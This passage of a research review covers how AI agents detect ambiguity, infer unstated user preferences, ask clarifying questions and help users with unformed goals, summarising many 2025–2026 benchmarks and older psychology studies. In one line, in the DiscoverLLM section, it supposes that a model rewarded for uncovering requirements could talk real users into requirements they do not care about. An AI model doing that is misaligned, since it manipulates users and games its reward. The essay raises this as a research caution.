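Factual errors were often the easiest for models to detect, while multiple matching entities and ranking criteria were harder. The strongest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, had more even results across the four types. Tao and colleagues argue that errors are easier to detect because they conflict with what the search finds, whereas an agent that finds two matching games can pick one and continue without meeting a contradiction. But a false statement isn't underspecification, so agents' success at catching errors is weak evidence of how well they notice open questions.

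Agents asked far more often in Tao and colleagues' experiment than in Wen and colleagues'. On 146 ambiguous steps that nine models all reached, they searched and then asked in 23–55% of cases. The prompt explains part of the difference. Tao and colleagues call it neutral, but it gives agents a tool for asking and tells them to use it if a search doesn't identify a unique answer. The form of the answer probably matters too. Each step needs one short answer, so two candidates are an obvious problem, while a report can include both.

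Agents that guessed after more than three searches passed only 51.9% of the ambiguous steps, slightly fewer than those that guessed sooner (56.5%) and far fewer than those that searched and then asked (93.4%). Tao and colleagues believe that the agents that kept searching had often seen several candidates and were uncertain, but didn't ask. Alternatively, harder steps may take more searching, in which case the extra searches did no harm. The 93.4% is also inflated, because the researchers wrote each clue to single out the right answer.

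Differences in per-step pass rates grow over a chain of steps. If guesses are independent, an agent that passes 56.5% of ambiguous steps will get through three of them about 18% of the time, compared with 81% for an agent that passes 93.4%. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 57% of all steps on average but reached the correct final answer in 40% of tasks. Removing the ambiguities raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's final accuracy from 41% to 81%.

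A stronger prompt warned agents that the questions were deliberately vague and told them to ask whenever two candidates fit. Average F1 for detection rose from 45% to 65%, but final accuracy rose only from 29% to 34%. One missed ambiguity is enough to make a chain fail, so accuracy gets the full benefit of better detection only when detection is close to perfect.

### Asking before the search or during it

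Giving an agent a search tool may discourage it from asking the user questions. *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 210 questions that each describe an obscure thing using only features it shares with a famous one. One describes hornussen, a Swiss team sport, in terms that also fit baseball. Agents could ask yes-or-no questions of a simulated user who knew the distinguishing details. The table shows the accuracy of three 2025 models, out of the eight tested in every condition.

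| Model | Search only | Questions only | Search and questions | All details given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.5% | 25.2% | 13.7% | 67.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.3% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 59.1% |
| o3 | 8.8% | 12.9% | 10.0% | 71.5% |

None of the eight models did better with both options than with questions alone, and seven did worse. GPT-5 used about four of the ten allowed steps on average, so it wasn't running out of steps. A more likely reason is that search results gave the agents a plausible answer, much as retrieved passages made Su and Cardie's models less likely to ask. On a sample of 50 questions, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 20% to as much as 40% when the researchers forced it to keep asking. The questions were built to defeat guessing, so the low scores exaggerate how often an ordinary search would go wrong.

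Some commercial products avoid this competition between searching and asking by asking the user questions before they search. According to *IntentRL* (2026), Qwen's deep research agent has a built-in step for this, and OpenAI's instructions for developers use a separate model. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) found that when Qwen's agent asked better opening questions, its reports also tended to be better, although a clear request could make both easier to write.

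Asking the user questions at the start works well when a request leaves out its scope, because an agent searching on the broader question may never notice that anything is missing. It helps less with the two games or the two football matches, which the agent discovers only partway through the search. According to Deng and colleagues, commercial agents ask once at the start and don't consult the user again.

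## Preferences the user has but does not state

Research agents overlooked missing preferences, and these are also hard to notice in everyday tasks because the request usually looks complete. If an agent moves Friday's review to an hour the user dislikes, every tool call still succeeds. The only sign of the mistake is the user's annoyance, which the agent may never hear about.

A test that checks only whether the agent finished the task won't show whether it met the user's unstated preferences. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) therefore also collected ratings from simulated users. A language model rewrote the requests for 74 web tasks, such as ordering food or sending an email, as four invented people might put them, including a retired person on a modest income and a manager with a deadline. Simulated users gave the top rating 84.1% of the time when agents fully completed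 the original request, but 62.7% of the time when they fully completed a rewritten one. For the completed rewritten requests, 25.9% of ratings were three out of five or lower.

These ratings are only a rough guide. Two human annotators gave the same rating as the simulated user in about 37% of cases, though they came within one point in nearly 80%. The user who rated the original requests had no invented personality, and so had fewer preferences a response could violate.

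Unstated preferences differ in how an agent can identify them. Some show in the user's past behaviour, such as regularly booking aisle seats. Some are so widely shared that an agent can assume them, such as wanting emergency calls to get through when a phone is on silent. Others can be identified only by asking the user.

### Preferences that show in the user's history

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) marks every missing detail as either recoverable from the user's history or available only by asking. Its 130 tasks run on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps, owned by an invented person named Jordan Avery. The agent gets a log of 3,051 events from Jordan's past, including orders, messages and workouts. It can also question a simulated Jordan, who answers only what it asks. For "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can find the restaurant in the log but has to ask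 Jordan for the time and party size.

Time and party size would normally count as missing task details, but this app fills in a default for both, so the agent can finish the booking without considering them, as it can with an unstated preference. Where possible, the researchers chose true values that differ from the defaults, so an agent that accepts a default usually gets the detail wrong.

In the table, an unnecessary request is one for something the log already settles, something irrelevant, or something the agent has already asked about.

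| Model | Actions completed | Details in the history: correct | Ask-only details: correct | Ask-only details: asked about | Unnecessary share of requests | Tasks fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 34% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 40% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 23% | 36.2% |
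| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 25% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 77.6% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 40% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 29% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 29% | 26.2% |

The models got 62–76% of the details in the history right. Sometimes they never considered the preference. Jordan always chooses where to sit and sits at the bar in Japanese pubs, but one agent booked one and left the seating at "No Preference". Other times they drew the wrong conclusion. An agent asked to start recording Jordan's "usual morning workout" chose a run, although Jordan had switched to cycling a month earlier.

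A model can infer many unstated preferences from a modest amount of user history. Qwen3.8-27B got 35% of the recoverable details right with no log and 63% with the 50 most relevant events, and the full log brought no further improvement. But real histories are probably harder to interpret. When the log gave weak or mixed evidence of a preference, the researchers edited it until the preference was clear. All the tasks also concern a single invented person.

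A user's history is also more useful for inferring some details than others. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) distinguishes values that specify what the user wants done, such as a destination or date, from values that specify how, such as a price range or cabin class. Destinations and dates change from one request to the next, but a person's price range and cabin class tend to stay the same, so an agent may be able to infer them.

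Yoon and colleagues tested this on 4,695 tool calls that each lacked such a value. The user's history contained the value several times, once, or not at all. When it was absent, the agent had to infer it from the user's related choices. For example, a user who picks cheap restaurants, visits free attractions and rents compact cars probably wants an economy flight, even if they have never booked one through the agent. With the whole history in its prompt but no clues from the current conversation, GPT-5 scored 53 out of 100 when the value appeared several times, 48 when it appeared once and 21 when it never appeared.

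Their own method, PREFINE, raised these scores to 82, 76 and 40. After each session, a language model guesses the user's preference, and the guess enters the agent's memory only if it passes a check against everything the user has done so far. Several systems that store and retrieve records of past behaviour did worse than giving GPT-5 the full history, which suggests that generalising from the records is harder than finding them.

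This test assumes that a preference carries over from one kind of purchase to another. Thrift often does, but someone who eats cheaply may still pay for extra legroom, and an agent that allowed for this would lose points.

### Details that only the user can supply

In *iPrefBench*, all seven models scored 25 to 46 percentage points lower on details they could learn only by asking the user than on details they could recover from the log. They asked about 11% to 44% of the ask-only details, even though they were instructed to ask when a detail mattered and the log didn't settle it. Kimi K3 got 39% of these details right while asking about only 16%, so some of its guesses were probably lucky.

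Ning and colleagues found two kinds of error when they read through failed runs. In some runs, the agent did not recognise that there was a choice to make. For example, one agent booked a round trip on whatever dates the app had filled in. In others, the agent recognised the choice but guessed. When Jordan wanted a ride "with friends", the agent assumed a group of at most four, but five people were going, which left one without a seat. Qwen3.8-27B often considered in its reasoning whether to ask, then justified guessing instead. Su and Cardie had found the same gap on trivia between recognising an open question and asking about it.

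Agents asked more questions when something blocked them. If Jordan's preferred option had sold out, they asked 2.3 times as many as usual. As the history log grew from empty to full length, Qwen3.8-27B asked fewer needless questions, but it also asked about a smaller share of the details it could learn only by asking, down from 34% to 21%. This is probably because a long log nearly always contains something that resembles an answer, such as the size of last month's party.

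Ning and colleagues then added a step before the task in which the agent had to look for gaps that the log couldn't fill and ask about them. The published percentages imply the following counts out of 113 ask-only details.

| Model | When it asks | Needed requests | Unnecessary requests | Ask-only details correct | Tasks fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | During the task only | 29 | 19 | 41.5% | 39.2% |
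| Claude Sonnet 5 | Also before starting | 96 | 130 | 82.0% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | During the task only | 24 | 10 | 29.4% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Also before starting | 78 | 50 | 65.0% | 35.4% |

The extra step roughly doubled the share of details the agents got right among those they could learn only by asking. It also led Claude Sonnet 5 to make an average of one unnecessary request per task. Of its 178 additional requests, 67 obtained a detail it needed, compared with 54 of 94 for Qwen3.8-27B. These figures don't include how many of the 54 tasks with nothing to ask about still led the agents to ask a question, so a false alarm rate for whole task requests can't be calculated from them.

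Some unstated preferences depend on circumstances. A user might like to eat outdoors except when a friend with hay fever is coming. The agent can learn this rule from the user's history, but it still has to find out who is coming tonight. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks of this kind among deliveries, restaurant visits and travel bookings for 56 invented users, whose preferences also change over time.

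Claude models averaged 46.0 out of 100 on the ordinary personalised tasks but 27.4 on those that left out a relevant circumstance. DeepSeek models fell from 44.1 to 27.8 and GLM models from 36.4 to 19.3. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents often fail to recognise when they know too little. That is plausible, but the scores measure task success, not whether agents asked for the missing information. Tasks with a missing circumstance also require more steps, since the agent must find the rule, notice that it depends on a missing fact, and get that fact from the user or the app.

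An agent that knows the user's preferences may still fail to act on them. When Chen and colleagues gave the models the true preferences for each task, DeepSeek models still averaged only 52.7 and Claude models 51.2. The models often chose whatever was popular or highly rated, which is easy to mistake for good service because many users would have been happy with those choices.

### Questions aimed at the wrong thing

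*PersonaCUABench* tests newer models. Its original requests state every requirement, so they serve as a rough control for the rewritten requests, which often leave some out. The table shows how often five of the nine models asked at least one question.

| Model | Information tasks, rewritten | Information tasks, original | Action tasks, rewritten | Action tasks, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 21.1% | 53.5% | 25.0% |
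| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 7.9% | 49.3% | 27.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 5.3% | 40.3% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0% | 2.6% | 31.2% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.4% | 0.0% |

On information tasks, where users left out the most, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked in more than 5% of runs with rewritten requests. GPT-6 Astra asked almost as often when the request was complete, so its questions are weak evidence that it noticed what was missing. The differences were larger on action tasks, but there agents often asked for approval instead of information. They asked in 78% of runs where the user wanted to review the result first, and in 16% of runs where the user told them to go ahead.

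The content of the questions supports this reading. The nine models asked 609 questions in total, of which 24% were about a requirement the user had omitted, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. GPT-6 Astra asked the most questions (158), but only 15% were about omitted requirements, compared with 42% of the 65 questions DeepSeek V4.1 Flash asked.

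Even a well-aimed question often failed to help. On information tasks, the agent met the omitted requirement after such a question in 10 of 33 cases, whereas agents met 61% of the same requirements when the original request stated them. On action tasks, a well-aimed question led to success in 14 of 20 cases. These percentages could easily shift because the counts are small and cover far fewer cases than the roughly 146 questions implied by 24% of 609.

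The results were weak partly because agents often mishandled what users did tell them. Average task completion fell from 69% for original requests to 44% for rewritten ones. In 59.9% of the runs that lost points, the agent worked on a requirement the user raised and still got it wrong. In 17.1% of them, all the lost points came from requirements the user never mentioned, and this share was higher for the older personas (22.9%) than for the experts (6.2%).

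Another reason was that in 78% of their answers the simulated users added details that the task didn't contain, and in 9% they contradicted it. One agent sensibly asked which year the user meant. All four personas answered 2025 or 2026, but the website held data for 2024, and all four runs failed. The added details may be realistic, since real people also have wishes that a benchmark's designers never wrote down, but the scoring can't credit an agent for following them.

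Li and colleagues also made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before acting. Its completion rate on rewritten requests went from 43.4% to 42.1%, which is within the margin of error. In a separate experiment, they showed it the user's profile, which included traits such as age, patience and liking for detail. The experts then got longer answers, and their satisfaction rose by 0.34 points on the five-point scale. The older users got shorter answers that met fewer of their requirements, and their satisfaction didn't improve. A profile seems to help an agent choose a style, but it doesn't reveal which requirements someone has left out.

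### Expectations that most people share

Models meet many unstated expectations without user history or clarifying questions, because training has made the expected behaviour their default. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens, using 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated half of the requirements for its task, and the researchers checked whether the output also met the other half.

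In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, and 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather. This makes sense because a summary suits nearly every reader, while a weather warning requires the model to think of a problem the prompt doesn't mention.

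Defaults also change between model versions. After an update, compliance with 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20%, almost twice the share for stated ones. GPT-4o, for example, became 48% less likely to write skimmable text between two versions released three months apart. The study appeared at a conference in July 2026, but its models are from the generation of GPT-4o, Llama 3 and o3-mini. It also concerns instructions that a developer writes once for many users. The developer may not learn for weeks that a default has changed, whereas someone with a single request can look at the result and ask again.

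Stating every requirement only partly solves the problem, because models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt contains many. They met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. Developers also tended to state requirements unnecessarily, since models would have met 65.2% of those in existing prompts anyway. Yang and colleagues got better results, with prompts more than 40% shorter, by using a program to search for the requirements worth stating.

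Defaults in writing style are fairly easy to train, because nearly every answer gives the model a chance to show them. When an agent changes settings on someone's phone, what the user expects depends on how the phone is already set up. In one scenario by Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, a user wants to share a colleague's wireless earbuds so they can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. Connecting the earbuds does what the user asked, but the phone is set to stereo with the balance far to the right, so each person would hear only part of the sound and at different volumes. A helpful agent checks the audio settings, switches to mono and centres the balance.

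Two experts reviewed every scenario to make sure most people would share the expectation. GPT-5.2-pro did everything expected in 51.4% of the 70 scenarios about unstated goals and 42.4% of the 33 about accessibility. Besides failing to look around, agents often switched on the main feature without adjusting the settings it depends on, or made a lasting change where the user needed a temporary one.

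A model's version number is also a poor predictor of its defaults. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of all scenarios, GPT-5.1 only 20.5% and GPT-5.2 33.7%. This fits the regressions Yang and colleagues found, and a user who relied on GPT-5 to account for preferences they hadn't stated could have lost that help by upgrading.

### Good defaults or more questions

When nearly everyone shares an expectation, a good default is better than a question. Questions about every setting would soon irritate users, and some users wouldn't know how to answer them. The person with the earbuds, for example, may never have heard of mono audio.

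A default can't satisfy people who want different things. No single answer length suits both a reader who wants every source and one who wants the gist. Popular choices have the same limit. In *VitaBench 2.0*, for example, agents picked highly rated items over ones that fitted the user. Because agents don't announce their defaults, the user may not realise that the agent made a choice.

Requiring a round of questions raised Claude Sonnet 5's success in *iPrefBench* by almost 15 percentage points, but requiring a question did not help GPT-6 Astra in *PersonaCUABench*. The results most likely differ because of what the agents had to find out. In *iPrefBench*, Jordan could supply a date, an amount or a number of guests in a few words, and the agent could type it straight into a form. The tasks in *PersonaCUABench* were longer, agents often got them wrong even with full instructions, and the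 answers to their questions were less reliable.

So asking seems most worthwhile for facts about the present occasion, such as how many people are coming or which friend paid for the tickets. The user knows these facts, and neither a default nor a history can supply them. For lasting habits, the history is usually the better source, since asking Jordan to name the usual restaurant defeats the purpose of having an assistant. But none of these experiments measured how much real people mind a needless question, so it is unclear whether the improvement in *iPrefBench* justifies asking one per task.

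Unstated preferences are difficult to detect when the user's history seems to reveal them but doesn't. Jordan's past rides with friends didn't show what a group of five would need, and years of morning runs didn't show which workout to record during a month of cycling. An agent can't always tell that a habit has changed, but it can mention its choice before acting on it. If it said "starting your usual run", Jordan could quickly correct it. Otherwise, the phone would record the wrong workout without showing an error.

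## Goals the user has not yet formed

When a goal is unformed, the user hasn't left out a detail they know but has yet to decide what they want. Someone who asks for help with a speech for a friend's wedding may not know whether it should be funny or moving. If the assistant asks, the user may say "I don't know", or may make up an answer because the question seems to call for one. A made-up answer is harder to handle because it looks exactly like a settled preference.

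Unformed goals are also hard to study because researchers can't write down the right answer and check whether the agent obtained it, as they can for a missing date or an ambiguous name.

### People who can't say what they need

Librarians knew this problem long before language models existed. Taylor, in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968), distinguished four levels of a question:

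- *Visceral need*: a vague dissatisfaction that the person probably can't put into words.
- *Conscious need*: an area of doubt that the person can describe, but only in a rambling way.
- *Formalized need*: a clear statement of the question.
- *Compromised need*: the question as the person puts it to the library, reworded to fit what its files might contain.

Taylor describes four levels of question formation. A librarian usually hears only the last and has to work back towards the earlier ones. In one of his examples, a request to check whether a certain place existed turned into a search for information on rat repellents. Most of the librarians he interviewed thought it critical to find out why the person wanted the information. He wrote that people often can't define what they want but can discuss why they need it. His evidence comes from interviews with librarians in specialised libraries.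 He gives no figures on how often requests change in this way, and he took the four levels from earlier work.

*ASK for Information Retrieval* (Belkin, Oddy and Brooks, 1982) describes users who recognise that they don't know enough to solve a problem but can't specify what would fill the gap. It calls this an *anomalous state of knowledge* (ASK). The search systems of the time looked for the document that best matched the request. This treats the request as a description of the ideal document, even though a document states what its author knows and the request comes from what the user doesn't know. Belkin and colleagues therefore thought it generally unrealistic to ask users exactly what they needed. They had users describe their problem instead, and turned each description into a network linking words that occurred close together.

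The researchers judged that only two of the 35 people in their study had a state of knowledge suited to best-match searching, but they did not base this on measured search results. They also drew on an earlier program, THOMAS, which needed no query. It showed the user documents and adjusted its model of the user's interests according to their reactions.

Most of these people had a purpose, even if they didn't know what information they needed. Someone with rats in the building can judge the advice by whether the rats go away. The wedding speaker may have no similar way to judge a speech, and asking why they need one will only reveal that a friend is getting married.

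### Preferences that form during a choice

Psychologists have found that people often work out a preference only when someone asks for it. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), describes an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, in which gamblers considered pairs of bets. In one pair, the first bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average:

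(11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 9

The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often. But when the researchers asked them for their lowest selling price for each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the first bet priced the second higher.

People's stated preferences can depend on the form of the question, which suggests that they aren't just reporting a ranking they already had. Slovic explains that people pay more attention to the amounts of money when they price a bet, and to the odds when they choose between bets. The effect mostly persisted when economists raised the stakes and clarified the instructions. It disappeared only in markets with repeated trades, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, which someone planning a single holiday doesn't get. An assistant that asks a traveller for a maximum price may therefore learn of a different preference than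 if it had shown the same traveller two flights.

Preferences that form this way may not last, either. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, had 28 students rate features of a job, such as a private office or a long commute, from −5 to +5. The students then chose between two imaginary job offers and rated the features again. Their average lean towards the chosen offer's features rose from 0.41 before seeing the offers to 0.95 when they decided, then fell to 0.10 a week later. In a second experiment with 82 students, the shift faded within 15 minutes.

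If an assistant saved "wants a private office" after such a choice, the preference could be gone by the next conversation. The evidence is limited because the jobs were imaginary and an experiment with 28 people could easily miss a small lasting effect. A user who has acted on a choice, for example by moving house for the job, may also keep the preference longer.

### A simulated user with a tree of intents

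Kim and colleagues tried to train models to help users with unformed goals. Their method, DiscoverLLM, needs a simulated user who doesn't know what it wants at first but can come to recognise it. They built one from a finished work, such as a short story. A language model lists the specific requirements the story meets, makes them gradually more general, and arranges them in trees. One branch might run from "includes an animal" to "includes a pet" down to "includes a cat". On average, a work produced five or six trees with about 27 requirements in total.

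The conversation starts with only some of the most general intents known to the simulated user. Each intent is *undiscovered*, *emerging* or *discovered*, and this state controls what the simulated user can say:

- It can state a discovered intent outright ("I want a cat, not a dog").
- It can only hint at an emerging one ("maybe a smaller animal?").
- If an intent is undiscovered, it can say that something feels wrong, but not what would be better.

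An intent can change state only after the more general one above it has been discovered. If the assistant's draft satisfies the intent, or the assistant asks about it explicitly, it becomes discovered at once. Each intent also has a random threshold between 0 and 1. A near miss, such as a dog when the hidden intent is a cat, adds 0.25 to a score, and the intent moves up one state if the score exceeds the threshold. Otherwise the score is subtracted from the threshold, so a lower score is enough later. Suppose the threshold for "cat" is 0.6. Drafts with a dog and a rabbit score 0.5, which is too low but reduces the threshold to 0.1. One more near miss on the next turn makes "cat" an emerging intent.

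The assistant's reward for each turn is:

reward = newly discovered intents − min(0.001 × tokens over the limit, 1)

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and the limit was 250 tokens for most of training. A 650-token reply that uncovers two intents earns 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, where 0.4 is the penalty for length. Because the penalty can't exceed 1, a long reply that uncovers at least one intent never scores below zero.

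To produce training data, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini reply to the same simulated users and used the reward to pick the better reply. They then trained two small models on the better conversations and on pairs of better and worse replies. In a final stage, they also trained Qwen3 8B through direct interaction with the simulated user. The table gives two scores for each kind of work after five turns. The first is the share of intents discovered, excluding those that every model or no model discovered. The second is the share of the most specific intents that the finished work satisfied, excluding those that no model satisfied.

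| Model | Creative writing | Technical writing | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.2 / 30.0 | 49.1 / 36.0 | 45.6 / 32.5 |
| Llama, told to help the user discover intents | 37.7 / 26.4 | 43.6 / 33.5 | 40.0 / 30.9 |
| Llama, trained | 42.4 / 28.4 | 49.0 / 35.9 | 51.6 / 37.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.2 / 30.4 | 40.7 / 33.7 | 47.0 / 32.0 |
| Qwen, told to help the user discover intents | 39.0 / 30.8 | 41.3 / 33.8 | 47.0 / 35.6 |
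| Qwen, trained | 45.2 / 33.7 | 48.2 / 35.5 | 48.7 / 38.6 |

Training usually helped, but the gains were modest and uneven. Llama didn't improve at technical writing. In creative writing, it uncovered more intents after training, but its final stories satisfied slightly fewer.

Llama did worse when instructed to help the user discover intents, because it mostly asked questions that the simulated user couldn't answer. Qwen responded to the same instruction by offering concrete options, and did better. This fits the theory, but it is weak evidence about people, because the simulator's rules make open questions fail. A simulated user who hasn't discovered "cat" can't answer "What type of pet?", whereas a real person might think for a moment and say "a cat, I suppose".

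The trained models also had to learn when to stop offering options. Untrained Qwen kept revising a single draft in 91% of the three-turn stretches examined. After training only on the better conversations, it offered several options or questions on all three turns in 43% of them. The version that uncovered the most intents in creative writing combined revising a single draft with offering options or questions. Both are necessary in the simulator because the simulated user can't discover "cat" until a reply has settled "pet".

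Seventy-five people then wrote a story, poem or personal essay with untrained Qwen, Qwen with the instruction, or the trained version. Of those who used untrained Qwen, 80% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 72% for Qwen with the instruction and 84% for the trained version. These percentages are consistent with groups of 25, which would mean that the trained and untrained versions differed by one person. People also finished sooner with the trained version and gave higher ratings from the third turn onward. Some said it had anticipated what they were thinking, while others found its options overwhelming or a bit standardised.

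### What a fixed tree can show

The simulated user's goal is already formed, although it is hidden from the simulated user. The whole tree comes from an existing story, so the right answer exists before the conversation begins. The experiment therefore shows whether a model can offer someone enough possibilities to recognise one they are already inclined to like. This skill is useful, and the need for it is probably common, since people often know what they want when they see it.

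The simulator can't show what happens when the options shape the goal. If the simulated user's goal is a story about a cat, a draft about a dog can only bring the user closer to wanting the cat. A real person might like the dog, keep it, and be just as happy. The simulator would score that story as a failure because only a story about a cat counts as success. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model how users discover goals, not how they construct them, and that a user with no initial direction would give the assistant more influence over the result.

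They checked one of their assumptions, that people don't abandon a goal once they have found it, against the 75 real conversations. Only four contained a real reversal, such as a switch from free verse to rhyme. But this doesn't show whether users discovered a goal they already had or constructed one during the conversation, because a user who adopted whatever the model suggested wouldn't reverse either. The sessions also averaged about 15 minutes, and nobody asked the writers later whether they still liked the tone they had chosen.

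The trained Llama kept its lead when the researchers ran the simulated user on GPT-5.4-mini or Claude Haiku 4.5, and when they made near misses three times as effective. But all of these versions still had a fixed tree, so the problem remains. A better test of influence would give people the same task but show them different sets of options. If their final goals depended on the options they saw, the model would be helping to create those goals, and the options it left out would matter a great deal.

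Training on real users would also require a different reward. Counting new requirements works in the simulator because every requirement in the tree is genuine. With real people, a model could earn the same reward by talking them into requirements they didn't care about.

### Preferences that an option brings up

A user may have a clear overall goal and still lack a preference about some detail until they learn that the detail exists. *ACCORD* (2026) calls this a *triggered* preference. For example, someone shopping for running shoes might never have heard of carbon-fibre plates, but want them once the agent mentions a shoe that has them. The benchmark compares triggered preferences with three other kinds in 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel tasks. A simulated user reveals each kind under a different rule.

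The table shows, for each kind of preference, the average share that agents satisfied in the tasks they completed. The averages cover five models, of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the strongest.

| Preference | When the simulated user reveals it | Shopping, average | Shopping, Claude | Travel, average | Travel, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | When the agent asks | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
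| Flexible | The flexibility, when the agent has trouble meeting it | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Unavailable | The second choice, when the agent says the first is unavailable | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Triggered | When the agent mentions the feature | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

(Flexible preferences score highest partly because an agent gets some credit even when it misses one.)

Triggered preferences were by far the hardest kind in shopping. The paper calls them the hardest in both domains, but in travel the agents did about as badly on requests where the user's first choice was unavailable, and Claude did slightly worse on those requests. The difference between the domains probably reflects luck more than skill. In travel, the agent chooses from about 14 options, one of which meets every preference, so it can satisfy a triggered preference without ever mentioning the feature,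 while in shopping it chooses from over a million products.

The shopping agents also gave users few chances to learn about the products. Claude sent users an average of 2.2 messages per completed task, and DeepSeek-V3.2 sent none in at least half of its completed tasks. If an agent buys the shoes without describing any of the options, the user can't learn about carbon-fibre plates before the purchase.

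The scores probably understate the agents' ability somewhat, because in separate checks the simulated user revealed a triggered preference in only 75–78% of the cases where it should have. These failures are too few to explain an average as low as 0.17. The shopping figure is also uncertain because the 100 tasks contain only about 35 triggered preferences.

The rule for revealing triggered preferences imitates a user discovering them, but often the preferences don't look like ones a user would form during the task. One simulated traveller refuses to fly with United, Alaska or American Airlines but mentions this only if the agent brings it up. A real traveller would have had such a list beforehand, so this is closer to an unstated preference. In a shopping task, the triggered preference is for a tub of protein powder with exactly 19 servings.

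*ACCORD* also tested whether agents do better when they must declare, before every step, whether they are unsure about any relevant preference, and message the user if they are. This made no consistent difference to the stronger models. Claude's score for triggered preferences in shopping went from 0.226 to 0.224. GPT-5.1's rose from 0.18 to 0.30, but there were so few cases that this could be chance. Llama 3.1 70B sent so many messages that its completion rate in travel fell from 96% to 23%.

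This is probably because the instruction directs the agent to the wrong evidence. An agent can notice that it doesn't know the user's shoe size, but it has no similar doubt about carbon-fibre plates because neither it nor the user has thought of them. The evidence is in the products, such as a feature that some good candidates have and others lack.

### Withheld goals and mistaken methods

An agent may also miss a goal that the user has fully formed. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The user expects it to schedule the payment for the end of the month on a credit card, but the chatbot pays immediately from the current account and triggers overdraft fees.

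The experiment uses classic planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or loading lorries. The user's goal is a set of two to six facts that should be true at the end, such as "block 5 is on block 1". The models saw only some of these facts, along with the plan the user expected, and had to name the whole goal. No model asked a question on its own, but the prompt did call for an answer. In a second run, the models had to write questions first, and another language model that knew the full goal answered them.

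The table shows the average share of the hidden facts that two models identified with the same final prompt.

| Puzzle | Gemma 4 26B, no questions | Gemma, after questions | Qwen3.5 27B, no questions | Qwen, after questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 33% | 66% | 44% | 47% |
| Snacks | 49% | 55% | 52% | 48% |
| Lorries | 37% | 52% | 66% | 57% |
| Rovers | 48% | 60% | 75% | 70% |
| Satellites | 30% | 37% | 55% | 51% |

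Asking questions helped Gemma on all five puzzles, but Qwen did worse on four of them. This was partly because the simulated user, though it often listed the entire goal, sometimes added false statements or claimed that nothing was missing. Qwen also added facts that weren't part of the goal to 36% of its answers after asking questions, up from 11%. Better questions and more reliable answers could fix these problems because the goal exists and the user can state it, but they wouldn't help a user who hasn't decided what they want.

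In other cases the user knows the goal but asks about the wrong way to reach it, which programmers call the XY problem. *XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang et al., 2026) contains 8,115 such requests, of which 6,272 are synthetic questions based on how-to guides. In one, a baker asks how to thicken icing that keeps sliding off cupcakes, when the actual problem is that the cupcakes are still warm. The request is clear and complete, but answering it as asked would not help the baker.

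Five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 1,557 questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. They steered the user away from the mistaken approach in 47–60% of their answers, compared with 79% for the highest-scored human answers. The models' answers focused mainly on the underlying goal 35–41% of the time, compared with 55% for the human ones. When choosing between two ready-made answers, the models picked the one that addressed the real problem in 71–84% of cases. As with ambiguous questions, they recognised the better response much more often than they produced it.

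The comparison with people isn't quite fair. A Stack Overflow question entered the benchmark only if someone had mentioned an XY problem in the discussion, so at least one person had already spotted it. The benchmark also has no requests in which the user's method is sound, so it doesn't measure how often a model would question a sound method.

Someone who knows about baking can spot a mistaken method because the request doesn't fit its obvious purpose. An unformed goal doesn't leave this evidence, because if the baker hasn't decided what the cupcakes should look like, there is no purpose specific enough for the method to conflict with. Taylor's advice to find out why the person is asking is therefore most useful for mistaken methods, but it also helps with unformed goals when they serve a larger purpose.

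### Signs of an unformed goal

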